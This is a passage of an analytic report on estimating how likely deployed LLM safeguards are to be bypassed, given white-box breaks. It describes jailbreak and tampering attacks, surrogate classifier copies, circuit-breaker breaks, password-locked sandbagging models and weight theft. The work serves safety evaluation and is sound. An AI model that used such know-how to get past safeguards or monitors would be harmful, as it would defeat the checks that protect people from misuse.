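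Proofpoint was judging its own product, and neither database entry includes how many emails got through or for how long. But if the company is right that the score was only interim, the case also shows that an attacker can benefit from copying one part of a system. A chatbot's safeguards are harder to copy this way when they return no score.

In *Targeting Alignment*, Noirot Ferrand, Beugin and colleagues (2025) measured how good a partial copy has to be, although they made their copies from the weights and not by sending queries. They started from the idea that a model trained to refuse harmful requests contains a safety classifier within its layers. They took the first part of an open model, added a linear classifier on top, and trained that classifier to predict whether the complete model would refuse.

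To compare each copy with the original, they used the F1 score, which equals

TP / (TP + ½(FP + FN)).

TP is the number of refusals the copy predicts correctly, FP the number it predicts that don't happen, and FN the number it misses. If a model refuses 100 requests, and the copy predicts 80 of those refusals and 20 that don't happen, the F1 score is 80%. Across five models with up to nine billion parameters, copies built from only the first fifth of the layers had F1 scores above 80% on ordinary requests.

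These small copies were much less reliable on attack texts. Noirot Ferrand and colleagues took strings that had fooled a complete model and tried them on its copies. The share that also fooled the copy didn't level off until the copy contained at least half of the model's layers. They concluded that smaller copies don't represent the safety classifier. An attacker, or a company judging how much a leak matters, could therefore badly overestimate a copy's value by testing it only on ordinary requests.

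Larger copies were very useful. A gradient attack on the complete Llama 2 model succeeded 22% of the time, while strings built on a copy with half its layers succeeded against the complete model 70% of the time. The researchers attribute this to an easier goal, since the attack on the copy only had to change a yes-or-no decision, not make the model begin its answer with a particular sentence. The comparison counts any answer other than a refusal as a success, including useless ones. On Qwen 2.5, the direct attack already succeeded 94% of the time, which left little room for improvement.

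A user who can only send queries can't build such a copy, because it contains the model's own early layers. The one layer that Carlini, Paleka and colleagues recovered doesn't help, since it is the model's last layer.

### Relatives, publications and theft

Attackers can learn some things about a closed system without querying it. Google's open Gemma 2 models split text into tokens the same way Gemini does, and Labunets and colleagues used this to format their inputs correctly. They also simulated their attack on Gemma to work out how many candidates to try at each step. A related open model can therefore save an attacker time even if no attack developed on it works on the closed system. The danger is greater when the open model closely resembles the target, which is why the STACK team advises against publishing safeguard classifiers.

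Published descriptions of a safeguard also help attackers, as the MELON paper did. A company can't withdraw a paper once people have read it, so the safeguard should hold even against attackers who know its design, as Kerckhoffs' principle requires. The description of Anthropic's probe is less useful to an attacker than the probe's weights would be, and Anthropic can retrain the probe without changing the published design.

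Someone who steals a model's weights can run it without the company's classifiers or account monitoring and can fine-tune away its refusals, which leaves no safeguards to bypass. If the thief shared the weights, anyone could also use them as an identical surrogate to develop attacks on the deployed model. Those attacks would still have to get past the classifiers, whose weights may not have leaked. The Llama 2 result suggests that even half of a model's layers could be a good surrogate for its refusal training, so an incomplete theft may not be harmless.

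### Closing the openings again

Companies can argue that these openings need not be permanent. Google restricted its fine-tuning interface within five months of the report, and Proofpoint's customers could remove the score headers without weakening the filter. A company can also retrain its classifiers so that a copy of the old version becomes outdated.

Regularly replacing a classifier might reduce the time attackers have a working copy of it. Suppose, as an invented example, that attackers have a 2% chance each month of obtaining a working copy. The chance that they still don't have one is 0.98¹², or about 78%, after one year and about 62% after two. If the company never changes the classifier, attackers will on average have a working copy for about 21% of those two years. If it replaces the classifier every three months and old copies become useless, the figure drops to about 3%.

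An old copy of a classifier may still be useful to attackers after the company retrains it, though, because companies usually retrain on much the same data, and models trained on similar data often share weaknesses. Retraining is also a far better defense for classifiers than for the main model, which is much harder to replace. Secrecy can therefore delay attacks on the parts of a safeguard that the company changes often, but it protects the other parts less as time passes.

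Not every opening was closing in 2026:

| Opening | Status in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Output probabilities | Missing from GPT-6 Astra, but still available on GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 with reasoning switched off |
| Fine-tuning | OpenAI was phasing it out, while businesses could reportedly still fine-tune Gemini and Claude |
| Moderation scores | OpenAI made them easier to get |
| Open relatives | The Gemma 2 weights are public, and Google can't recall the copies that people have downloaded |

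The information about GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 comes from *GPT-5.1/5.2*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum. The developer who started it had a legitimate reason for wanting the probabilities, which was to see how confident the model was when it sorted items into categories. Adjusting token scores also has legitimate uses, such as keeping a model's output to a required format. Small learning rates often make training more stable, so Labunets and colleagues doubted that restricting them would work as a general remedy. In *OpenAI is winding down the fine-tuning API and platform*, another forum thread, a developer asks whether the money they spent on a fine-tuned model will be wasted. OpenAI says in its notice that fine-tuned models will keep running until it retires their base models.

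Outside auditors lose access along with everyone else. Labunets and colleagues used the standard developer tools to find the flaw in Gemini's interface, and Google fixed it as a result. Carlini, Paleka and colleagues depended more on OpenAI's cooperation. They attacked only the five production models for which they had advance permission, and OpenAI asked them not to publish the sizes of two. A company that removes scores from its public product can still give chosen testers extra feedback, as OpenAI did for Astra's red-teamers. But the company then decides which researchers get more to work with than an ordinary user.

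## Safeguards tested under both kinds of access

A white-box test of one defence and a black-box test of another differ in both the attacker's access and the strength of the defence. Some researchers have avoided this problem by attacking the same defence with and without access to its internals. White-box attacks usually do better, by anywhere from a few percentage points to more than seventy, but in some tests black-box attacks do better.

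### Models with biology knowledge removed

Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) ran a broad test of this kind in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*. They applied eight "unlearning" methods to Llama 3 8B, a small open model, to try to make it forget biology that could help someone build a weapon. They saved each training run at eight stages and added one model released by other researchers, for a total of 65 models. They measured the remaining knowledge with multiple-choice questions on which guessing scores 0.25 and the original model scores 0.70.

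The researchers attacked every model in eleven ways. Five attacks changed only the prompt. Two of these used gradients to choose the text, one used the model's word probabilities, and one had another language model propose and improve text. The fifth was a single prompt the researchers wrote by hand.

The other six attacks tampered with the model itself. Two altered its internal states and one deleted 15% of its weights. The remaining three trained it further, one on ordinary Wikipedia text and two on biology papers. Of the two that used biology papers, one adjusted all the weights and the other adjusted only a small added set.

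The table shows the most successful version of each method. Each percentage is the share of the lost accuracy that an attack restored. For example, representation rerouting lowered accuracy from 0.70 to 0.26, and the best tampering attack raised it to 0.66, restoring (0.66 − 0.26) / (0.70 − 0.26), or 91%, of the loss.

| Method | What the training does | After removal | After best input attack | After best tampering attack |
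|---|---|---|---|---|
| GradDiff | Makes the model worse at predicting dangerous text | 0.25 | 0.27 (4%) | 0.67 (93%) |
| RMU | Disturbs internal states on dangerous text | 0.26 | 0.34 (18%) | 0.57 (70%) |
| RMU + LAT | Adds training against altered internal states | 0.32 | 0.39 (18%) | 0.64 (84%) |
| RepNoise | Pushes internal states towards random noise | 0.29 | 0.30 (2%) | 0.65 (88%) |
| ELM | Imitates a model that lacks the knowledge | 0.24 | 0.38 (30%) | 0.71 (102%) |
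| Representation rerouting | Moves internal states in unrelated directions | 0.26 | 0.28 (5%) | 0.66 (91%) |
| TAR | Trains against simulated fine-tuning | 0.28 | 0.29 (2%) | 0.36 (19%) |
| PB&J | Removes certain directions from internal states | 0.31 | 0.32 (3%) | 0.64 (85%) |

White-box attacks broke representation rerouting, but input attacks barely did. The methods also rank differently against tampering than against input attacks. RMU resisted tampering better than any method except TAR, but only ELM did clearly worse than RMU against input attacks. TAR looks best overall, but the TAR and GradDiff models could barely write fluent text, so few people would want to use them.

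Che and colleagues also report that tampering undid the best unlearning methods within 16 training steps, although their list of settings includes runs of up to 50 steps. For six of the eight methods, a single step on 64 harmless biology texts raised accuracy by more than 25 percentage points. One step on harmless texts could hardly have taught the model the dangerous material, so most of the knowledge must still have been in the weights, even though the five input attacks mostly failed to elicit it.

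### How well tampering predicts input attacks

Each model in this test has eleven scores, one for each attack. Che and colleagues used principal component analysis to find a few weighted sums of the scores that capture most of the differences between models. Three sums captured 89% of the variation, compared with the 27% (3/11) expected if the scores varied equally and independently. This suggests that many of the attacks exploit related weaknesses.

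That figure doesn't mean that the success of tampering attacks predicts the success of input attacks. The success rates of the input attacks were closely correlated with each other (0.78 to 0.97), while those of the tampering attacks were more weakly correlated with each other and with the input attacks. Many of the 65 models were also stages of the same training run, so they would resemble each other anyway.

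The best of the five input attacks usually restored more knowledge on models where altering internal states, deleting weights or training on harmless text also restored more. Training on biology papers was more useful as a cautious estimate of how much input attacks could restore. On 64 of the 65 models, the better of the two methods for this training restored at least as much knowledge as the best input attack.

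The UK's AISI provided a harder test, a private input attack known only to the co-authors from AISI. The correlations weakened, though deleting weights and training on harmless text still predicted its success. Fine-tuning matched or beat the private attack on 60 of the 65 models. On the other five, a company that used fine-tuning as its worst case would have underestimated what a prompt could do.

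Che and colleagues also tried to predict the best input attack's success from other attacks. When they used four attacks as predictors, adding tampering results improved the fit from 0.77 to 0.83, where 1 is perfect. Tampering results didn't help predict the average input attack's success. On a different biology test from AISI, most kinds of tampering predicted little beyond what the two tests already had in common.

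The team repeated the work on nine ready-made versions of Llama 3 8B, eight meant to refuse harmful requests and one meant to comply. Fine-tuning beat the five input attacks on all eight models meant to refuse, but nine models were too few to show a reliable correlation. Fine-tuning did not usually beat Cascade, a private attack from Haize Labs that works over several turns of conversation, while the tampering tests used only single messages.

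These results don't cleanly compare white-box and black-box attackers. Two of the five input attacks used gradients, and a third needed word probabilities. The attack that used a second language model relied on the target's accuracy, which attackers can measure only on questions whose answers they already know. Only the handwritten prompt required no more than a text box. Users limited to these five attacks would therefore do worse than the results in the table, but users with months to work or a large crowd might do better. The experiments also covered only one small model, without classifiers or bans.

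The results also depend on which attacks are tested. In *SoK*, Hong, Wu and colleagues (2025) tested 20 attacks on 11 models and found that leaving out a single method could reverse the apparent advantage of one category of attack over another. They also found that an attack may fail because the model can't carry out a disguised request, which doesn't make the model safer. A stronger input attack could have considerably narrowed the gap for representation rerouting.

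### Circuit breakers

Representation rerouting is also a defence against jailbreaks, under the name "circuit breakers". The training changes the internal states that harmful requests produce, so the model writes nonsense instead of a harmful answer. Zou and colleagues, who introduced it in 2024, reported that most attacks failed even when the attacker could change the model's embeddings without limit. Embeddings are the lists of numbers into which a model converts words, and most possible lists don't correspond to any word. The attack succeeded on 15.7% of requests to a defended Mistral 7B and 9.6% of requests to a defended Llama 3 8B.

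That July, *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers* (Schwinn and Geisler, 2024) raised both figures to 100%. A different optimiser and a more sensible starting text first brought them to 57.2% and 51.7%. Schwinn and Geisler then collected 20 answers to each request during the attack and counted a success if any answer was harmful, so part of the rise to 100% came from giving the attacker more tries. An automated judge scored the answers. Schwinn and Geisler checked by hand 20 answers per model that it had judged harmful, and found only one mistake.

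The result refuted the developers' claim, but a company could learn little from it about what its users could do. The same attack also succeeded on 100% of requests to three models without circuit breakers, so it couldn't distinguish a defended model from an undefended one. Schwinn and Geisler call this attacker unrealistically strong for testing proprietary models and recommend the attack mainly as a sanity check. An attacker with unlimited control over the embeddings should always succeed, so a low success rate suggests something is wrong with the test.

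Evidence from attackers with less access came from other work. Schwinn and Geisler mention evaluations, still under way at the time, in which people got past circuit breakers with handwritten jailbreaks. Fifteen months later, the reinforcement-learning attack by Nasr and colleagues reached a 100% success rate using output probabilities but no gradients. The white-box break came before a more practical one, but an attack that breaks every model can't help predict which defences will fail in practice.

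In autumn 2024, Gray Swan AI ran a public competition that could have shown how well circuit breakers withstand attacks by many people. The company's head, Matt Fredrikson, had co-written the circuit-breaker paper. According to Gray Swan (2024), 631 people made about 100,000 attempts on 25 models, an average of 4,000 per model. A participant's blog post, *Gray Swan AI*, says that three of these were the company's own Cygnet models, which use circuit breakers. But the company's announcement gives only totals for the whole competition, so it doesn't show how many attempts a Cygnet model withstood.

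White-box attacks on circuit breakers also differ greatly in how well they work. *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (2026) describes models trained to hide an ability unless the prompt contains a password. In one such model without circuit breakers, a single fixed change to the internal states restored 99% of the hidden ability. In a model with circuit breakers, the same change restored nothing, and even fine-tuning recovered at most 19%. But anyone with the weights could disable the circuit breakers by removing the small set of added weights that contained them. A researcher who had tried only the fixed change or fine-tuning might have reported that the defence survived a white-box attacker.

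### Image classifiers

Image classifiers offer a cleaner comparison because a standard test, AutoAttack, runs both white-box and black-box attacks on the same model, with the same limit on how much the image can change. Three of its four attacks compute gradients. The fourth, Square Attack, makes random changes to the image and keeps those that help, using up to 5,000 queries that return the model's scores. *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (2020) introduced AutoAttack and reported separate results for each attack on 49 models.

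| Model | Accuracy without attack | Under the best gradient attack | Under Square Attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, most robust model | 89.7% | 59.5% | 66.6% |
| CIFAR-10, standard adversarial training | 87.1% | 44.3% | 53.1% |
| CIFAR-10, largest gap | 93.8% | 0.5% | 71.4% |
| CIFAR-10, query attack stronger | 79.3% | 32.3% | 20.4% |
| ImageNet, adversarial training | 63.4% | 27.7% | 46.8% |
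| MNIST, largest advantage for queries | 98.5% | 93.6% | 88.0% |

The paper's main group of CIFAR-10 results covers 25 models. On 17 of them, accuracy was 6 to 14 points higher under Square Attack, a black-box random search, than under the best gradient attack, so the white-box result was a fairly good guide to the black-box one. The gap was 22 to 71 points on the other eight, which were also the models whose developers had overstated robustness the most, by 15 to 40 points. A flawed defence can apparently stop a random search but not a good gradient attack.

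The protection on those eight models may be weaker than it looks, because Square Attack is a fixed program that nobody adapted to each defence or ran beyond 5,000 queries. But it had the advantage of exact scores, which a deployed safeguard usually hides.

On eight of the nine MNIST models, Square Attack did better than every gradient attack. As with other cases of hardness inversion, this suggests that the gradient attacks were weak. To catch such cases, the public leaderboard for such models now shows a warning whenever Square Attack lowers accuracy by over 0.2 points more than the gradient attacks did (*RobustBench*, 2020).

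*RobustBlack* (Djilani, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2024) tested more black-box attacks on the leaderboard's ImageNet models, including attacks built on other models. The strongest attack succeeded more than 80% of the time against an undefended model. Standard adversarial training lowered every attack's success rate to below 17%.

| Target | AutoAttack | Square Attack | Best of the other black-box attacks |
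|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, standard adversarial training | 50.5% | 20.6% | 4.6% |
| WideResNet-50, standard adversarial training | 42.9% | 15.1% | 3.8% |
| ConvNeXt-L, adversarial training with extra data and pretraining | 26.0% | 8.6% | 1.5% |
| Swin-L, adversarial training with extra data and pretraining | 26.0% | 8.7% | 1.7% |

Square Attack's success rate was between 33% and 41% of AutoAttack's on these four models. Djilani and colleagues conclude that white-box robustness can serve as a proxy for black-box robustness, and the figures support this for models trained in similar ways. But the model ranked second against AutoAttack often did worse against black-box attacks than much older defences. This model combined a robust network with an ordinary one, and Djilani and colleagues suspect that the ordinary network made it vulnerable to attacks built on other ordinary networks.

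The black-box figures also depend on which surrogate models the attacker has to practise on. One attack that combines several surrogates with queries succeeded 1.3% of the time against Swin-L, and 12.6% of the time when Djilani and colleagues gave it robust surrogates. Publishing a well-defended model may therefore help attackers beat other well-defended models.

*Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) shows the same effect in systems that answer questions about pictures. The systems shared a language model but used different components to read images. A white-box attack on one of these components, FARE, succeeded 13.8% of the time. Attacks built on SimCLIP, which was also trained for robustness, succeeded against FARE 11.8% of the time, and attacks built on the ordinary CLIP component never did. The gap between white-box and black-box success was therefore 2 percentage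 points with SimCLIP as the surrogate and about 14 with CLIP.

Another layer of defence can widen the gap. According to *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021), a simple detector catches AutoAttack's altered images so easily that almost none would succeed in practice. But AutoAttack wasn't designed to evade that detector, and an attack that was might do better.

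### Production classifiers

Companies have given government researchers more access to their safeguards than users get, but the published accounts describe grey-box tests. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* reports that the company gave red-teamers direct access to classifier scores, which helped them refine their attacks. CAISI is the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

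OpenAI describes joint red-teaming of its safeguards against biological misuse. CyberScoop reports that, for the tests of GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) received prototypes of the safeguards, models without guardrails, internal policy guidance and access to the models that monitor safety. The law firm Burges Salmon says AISI could also read the monitor's written reasoning and found more than a dozen vulnerabilities. AISI confirms that both companies shared non-public tools and details of their safeguards.

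These accounts don't mention anyone computing gradients through a production classifier, and they don't compare the results with what the same testers could have found through the ordinary product. A company could make that comparison fairly easily by giving two equally skilled teams the same time and target, letting only one see the scores, and publishing both results.

### Four possible outcomes

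The cases fall into four groups, depending on which attacks worked. The columns include attackers who saw scores or output probabilities, because few tests limited the attacker to labels.

| | An attack without the weights got through | Attacks without the weights failed or gained little |
|---|---|---|
| A white-box attack got through | Circuit breakers against jailbreaks; StruQ | Representation rerouting for biology; the CIFAR-10 model with the 71-point gap |
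| White-box attacks failed or did worse | Most MNIST models; the five unlearned models on which AISI's prompts beat fine-tuning | TAR; a new jailbreak detector, in a small test |

By the containment argument, a white-box attacker can do anything a black-box attacker can, so the cases in the lower left, where only black-box attacks succeeded, come from incomplete white-box tests. The UK team beat the classifiers around Claude Sonnet 4.5 with queries alone, so those classifiers belong in the upper left, with safeguards that can be broken under either kind of access.

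The lower-right group is the hardest to trust. *Bounded Reachability & Jailbreak Detection via Contraction-Constrained State Space Models* (2026) tested its detector with a gradient attack on 20 prompts. The attack had to bring the score down to zero, but it lowered the average only from 3.681 to 3.675. The detector may be strong, or the limit on changes to the embeddings may have been too tight for any attack to work.

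Published cases are also a biased sample. Researchers have little reason to write up a black-box attack that failed on a defence someone has already broken. Suppose white-box attackers have broken 100 defences, and black-box attackers could bypass 40 of them. If researchers publish 80% of the successful black-box tests and 20% of the failures, readers will see 32 successes and 12 failures, and may conclude that 73% of broken defences can also be bypassed with black-box access. The bias can also lower the figure, since a company may prefer to publish the attacks its product survived. If the two publication rates were swapped, readers would see 8 successes and 48 failures, a success rate of 14%.

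Complete records avoid this problem, so AISI's record of jailbreaking every model it tested, which Davies also mentions, is more informative than a list of selected successes. Che and colleagues reported the results of both input and tampering attacks on all eight unlearning methods, whether or not the attacks succeeded. If an attack succeeds when it restores at least 15% of the accuracy lost to unlearning, all eight methods failed against tampering, and three also failed against input attacks. If it has to restore at least half, every method except TAR failed against tampering, and none failed against input attacks.

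## Turning a white-box break into an estimate for a deployed system

When researchers break a company's safeguard with access to the weights, the company has to estimate how much more likely its users are to bypass it. Published cases are too biased a sample to answer this directly, but the company can work through the reasoning with invented numbers to see which ones matter most. The numbers in the calculations below are illustrative unless a source is named.

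### How much a break can teach

Suppose a company has complete records of 100 earlier defences. White-box attackers broke 95 of them. Users bypassed 60 of those 95 in deployment, and none of the other five. From these records alone, the company would estimate a 60% chance that users will bypass a new defence. If white-box attackers then break the new defence, the estimate rises to 60/95, or 63%, and if they fail, it falls to zero.

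The break provides so little information because breaks are almost as common among the defences that users never bypassed. White-box attackers broke all 60 of the bypassed defences and 35 of the other 40, so a break is only 1.14 times as common among the bypassed defences. Multiplying the original odds of bypass, 60 to 40, by 1.14 gives odds of 60 to 35, which is the 63% probability. Surviving the test would give the company far more information, but only five defences in 100 survive.

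The zero assumes that users never bypass a survivor. By the containment argument, this holds only if the white-box test allowed everything users can do. Otherwise, users may have bypassed some of the five survivors too. The table keeps the total at 60 bypassed defences and varies only how many of them were survivors.

| Survivors that users bypassed | Chance of a bypass after a break | Chance of a bypass after survival |
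|---|---|---|
| 0 of 5 | 63% | 0% |
| 1 of 5 | 62% | 20% |
| 2 of 5 | 61% | 40% |
| 3 of 5 | 60% | 60% |

In the last row the test is worthless, because the company's final estimate is 60% whatever the result. Five survivors are also too few for a precise estimate. Even if users bypassed none of them, the true bypass rate among survivors could be as high as 45% at the 95% confidence level.

Testing with a weaker attacker can be more informative. Suppose a team with ordinary accounts and one week breaks 50 of the 100 defences, and users later bypass 45 of those 50. A break by this team raises the estimated chance of a bypass from 60% to 90%, and a failure lowers it to 30%. So a company that learns of a white-box break should ask what the attackers needed to achieve it.

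### Four routes to a bypass

What the attackers needed matters because users can get past a safeguard in different ways, and a break may bear on only one of them:

- An attack prepared elsewhere works. The attacker may have built it on an open model, bought it or found it online.
- A search by queries finishes before the company stops the accounts.
- A person finds a way by ingenuity, trying ideas by hand.
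- The system's closedness fails. The weights may leak, an interface may start returning scores, or the attacker may get into an account that the safeguards don't cover.

Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) divides the problem similarly. It treats publicly available universal jailbreaks as the most important threat. Given the company's safeguards, it judges that attackers are unlikely to create their own jailbreak, transfer one that isn't public, exploit an exemption for trusted users or steal the weights. To guard the exemptions, Anthropic pays outside firms to look for leaked access keys on sale.

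If the four routes succeed with chances a, b, c and d, and are independent, then

chance of a bypass = 1 − (1 − a)(1 − b)(1 − c)(1 − d).

The routes are rarely independent, because a badly trained classifier is weak against all of them. This shared cause makes the routes succeed together, so the formula overstates the chance that at least one does. For three routes that each have a 30% chance of success, the formula gives 1 − 0.7³, or 66%. Now suppose the 30% is an average over two equally likely cases, a weak classifier that each route has a 55% chance of beating and a strong one that each has a 5% chance of beating. At least one route succeeds 91% of the time against the weak classifier and 14% of the time against the strong one, which averages to 53%.

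The formula can also give too low a figure, because one route may tend to succeed where another fails. This might happen if a company trains its classifier so heavily against attacks from public models that the classifier becomes weaker against direct queries. Without knowing how the routes are related, the company can say only that the chance that at least one works lies between the largest single chance and the sum of the chances, here between 30% and 90%.

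A weakness shared by every layer of defence is bad for the company, because an attacker needs only one attack that gets past them all. When two classifiers each miss 10% of attacks, 1% get past both if their misses are independent, but up to 10% do if they have the same blind spots.

The adjustment that Timm and colleagues make for near-duplicate jailbreaks deals with a similar problem. They measure how many techniques each pair of jailbreaks has in common, as a share of all the techniques in the pair. For n equally successful jailbreaks with the same overlap ρ between every pair, their formula for the effective number of different ones reduces to

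n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ).

Ten jailbreaks with an overlap of one half count as only 1.8 unrelated ones, so the estimated effort of finding one is 5.5 times as high as if all ten were unrelated.

### Three deployments

Monitoring affects some routes to a bypass much more than others. For example, a small, skilled team might spend a year looking for a universal jailbreak under one of three setups: the company has no monitoring, it bans accounts after ten flags, or it combines those bans with identity checks that raise the price of a new account from $5 to $500.

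Suppose 30% of such teams could write a search program like the UK team's. At the prices in the earlier example, the search costs $330 without monitoring, about $165,000 with bans and about $16.5 million with identity checks. If every team can afford the first amount, one in ten the second and one in 1,000 the third, the search succeeds for 30% of teams without monitoring, 3% with bans and 0.03% with identity checks.

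For attacks that rely on ingenuity, suppose one handmade try in 2,000 produces a universal jailbreak and the company flags every failure. An unmonitored team gives up after 500 tries. If the company bans accounts, the team gives up after losing 20 of them, which takes 200 tries. If the company also checks identities, the team has only one account and gets ten tries.

An attacker can easily try a few finished attacks from one account, so the chance that one works is 3% in every deployment. There is a 2% chance of a leak during the year and a 50% chance that the leak leads to a jailbreak, so the chance of a jailbreak through a leak is 1%.

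| Route | No monitoring | Bans | Bans and identity checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack prepared elsewhere | 3% | 3% | 3% |
| Search by queries | 30% | 3% | 0.03% |
| Ingenuity | 22.1% | 9.5% | 0.5% |
| Closedness fails | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| Any route, if independent | 47.7% | 15.7% | 4.5% |

The main danger is automated search in the deployment without monitoring, ingenuity in the one with bans, and attacks prepared elsewhere in the one with identity checks. In the third deployment, a stricter limit on flags would achieve almost nothing, and the company would do better to make its classifiers less like any model that attackers can download. The main danger also depends on the attacker, since a team that can't write the search program would rely mostly on ingenuity even without monitoring.

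The effect of a white-box break depends on which row it changes. Suppose researchers break the company's own classifier with a gradient-based method that only works with the weights. The company now knows that a leak would certainly lead to a jailbreak, so its estimate for the fourth route rises from 1% to 2%. Suppose instead that the researchers had the weights but broke the classifier by typing prompts. This might double the company's estimate of how often a handwritten attempt works, to one in 1,000.

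| What the company has learned | No monitoring | Bans | Bans and identity checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| No break | 47.7% | 15.7% | 4.5% |
| A break that needs the weights | 48.2% | 16.6% | 5.4% |
| A break by hand | 59.2% | 23.7% | 5.0% |

With bans alone, the break by hand adds eight percentage points and the gradient break adds one. With identity checks, the gradient break matters slightly more than the break by hand, because few people get enough tries to repeat the break by hand. In a third case, the researchers publish a text that works on the deployed product as it stands. The first route is then close to 100% in all three deployments until the company patches the flaw, regardless of how the researchers found the text.

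### One answer or a universal jailbreak

All these figures are for a universal jailbreak, and a single harmful answer is far easier to get. Anthropic reports that in its seven-day public challenge, 339 participants got past the classifiers on the first question and four got answers to all eight. Counting one answer as a bypass therefore gives about 85 times as many successful attackers in that challenge as requiring all eight. The four who answered all eight needed at least 33 hours each and 50 on average. After they had seven answers, the eighth took at least three more hours of active work.

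A grading program also told the participants how complete their answers were, which is help that real attackers lack. The hours would therefore underestimate the time needed by an attacker who can't check the chemistry. But the deployed classifiers were smaller than the tested ones and tuned to block fewer harmless requests, so Anthropic warns that they may be easier to bypass.

Suppose that one handmade try in 50 in the illustrative model yields a single harmful answer. The chance that a team succeeds by ingenuity then rises from 9.5% to 98% with bans, and from 0.5% to 18% with identity checks. A company could truthfully describe the same safeguard as almost certain to fail or as fairly secure, depending on which event it counts as a failure.

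The right definition depends on how much help the harm requires. Anthropic assumes in its report that someone without expertise would need dozens of answers over weeks or months to make a weapon. When it introduced the safeguards, Anthropic said they were not meant to stop non-universal jailbreaks or prevent people from extracting single, commonly available facts. It acknowledges in the report that protection is lower against threats that need only a little guidance. If a few answers are enough for some attack, the easier definition applies, and the 4.5% in the table is almost no guide to the risk.

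### More attackers and more time

A deployed product faces many attackers, but their chances of success aren't independent, so multiplying them would be a mistake. A leak helps every attacker. A finished attack that fails for one team will probably fail for the others, since they practise on the same open models. In the illustrative model, leaks and finished attacks therefore count once for the whole group, while search and ingenuity count separately for each team.

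| Number of teams | No monitoring | Bans | Bans and identity checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47.7% | 15.7% | 4.5% |
| 10 | 99.8% | 74.0% | 8.9% |
| 100 | Nearly 100% | Nearly 100% | 43.5% |

If all four routes had been independent for each team, the last figure would have been 99%. Even 43.5% may be too high, because the teams' own ideas overlap. When the system is behind identity checks, ingenuity is again the main danger with 100 teams, because together they get 1,000 tries. A company that relies on an estimate for one attacker can therefore choose the wrong defence.

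The people who find a jailbreak may not be the ones who misuse it. Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025) point out in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* that a much larger group can look for jailbreaks once a product is public, and that harmless users may find one and share it. Anyone who reads about it then has an attack that someone else prepared.

The main source of risk changes over the year. Suppose the 100 teams arrive evenly over the year and the finished attacks are ready on the first day. The chance of a bypass behind identity checks is then about 4% in the first week, three-quarters of it from the finished attacks. By the end of the year the chance is 43.5%, most of it from ingenuity. A test just before release that tries every known jailbreak therefore covers most of the first week's risk but much less of the year's.

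How long a bypass lasts also matters. Anthropic reports that adjusting the classifiers can often fix a flaw in one to ten days, while a more fundamental flaw may take weeks or months. In one simulation by Clymer and colleagues, the risk passes the developer's limit three months after a universal jailbreak appears and completely defeats the safeguards. They conclude that a developer who responds within one month would be in time, but this result depends on example settings and on the harms taking a long time to carry out.

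### How safety cases treat access

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Clymer and colleagues wrote one for a hypothetical developer worried about novices, whom they define as people with little experience in the field and less than $30,000. They measure safeguards by how much time attackers need to get around them. Testers try to get answers to a set of harmful requests, and the developer records how many each tester has obtained after each hour of work.

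To connect this to harm, let Q be the number of useful requests that a novice makes per day without safeguards, and E(r) the time needed to get past the safeguards for r requests. The novice then reaches the same point in the project after

r/Q + E(r)

days instead of r/Q. Suppose a project needs 60 answers, at two a day. It takes 30 days without safeguards, and 75 if getting past them takes another 45. If 20% of novices would persist for 30 days and 4% for 75, the safeguards prevent four-fifths of the projects from getting that far, although they block none of them permanently. Clymer and colleagues then subtract the harm that novices would have caused without the AI system.

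They require testers to have at least as much access to the model and its safeguards, and at least as much information, as novices will have. Testers must also be more skilled on average than novices and have good reasons to try hard, so the developer pays them for successes and doesn't give them shares in the company. Under these conditions, the time testers need should be a cautious estimate of the time a novice needs.

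The rule sets a minimum, so a team with the weights would also satisfy it. If such a team needed months to break the safeguards, that would be strong evidence that novices would too. If it needed an afternoon, the developer could not tell whether users could do the same, like the company whose defence was among the 95. Clymer and colleagues warn that evaluations can be too conservative and burden companies unnecessarily. Testers with slightly more access than a novice are therefore more useful for estimating a novice's effort than testers with full access.

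The AI Security Institute's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* proposes measuring the effect of bans separately, because testing all the safeguards at once is often impractical. In the main test, the developer doesn't close testers' accounts but tells them when it would have done so, and adds time to their score. A second team measures how long it takes to get around the identity checks, and experts estimate the effect of illegal methods that testers can't use. If a tester would have lost 20 accounts and regaining access takes three hours each time, the developer adds 60 hours, or 800 if identity checks raise the three hours to 40.

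The fourth route gets the least attention. The AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* asks developers to state which attackers they have in mind and what they assume about them, but it leaves out protection against model theft. Clymer and colleagues judge that no outsider seems likely to be both motivated and able to remove the safeguards. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) explains why this gap can be serious. If evaluators have access that attackers lack, such as the ability to fine-tune the model, a developer may treat the difference as a margin of safety. A thief would have the same access as the evaluators, so preventing theft is critical to any argument that depends on that margin.

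Anthropic does include weight theft in its own argument, but it gives no probability for any route. Its 2025 report says that no one can yet make confident quantitative statements about the risk of catastrophe from this kind of misuse. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) again separates publicly known universal jailbreaks from other threats, and lists controls against weight theft among its protections. It rates the overall risk from known types of chemical and biological weapons as "very low but not negligible". Outsiders can't check how much each route contributes to a rating like this, as they could with numbers like those of Clymer and colleagues, who call their own model a toy with highly uncertain parameters. Clymer and colleagues also say that their kind of safety case is hard to make when a few requests are enough to cause serious harm.
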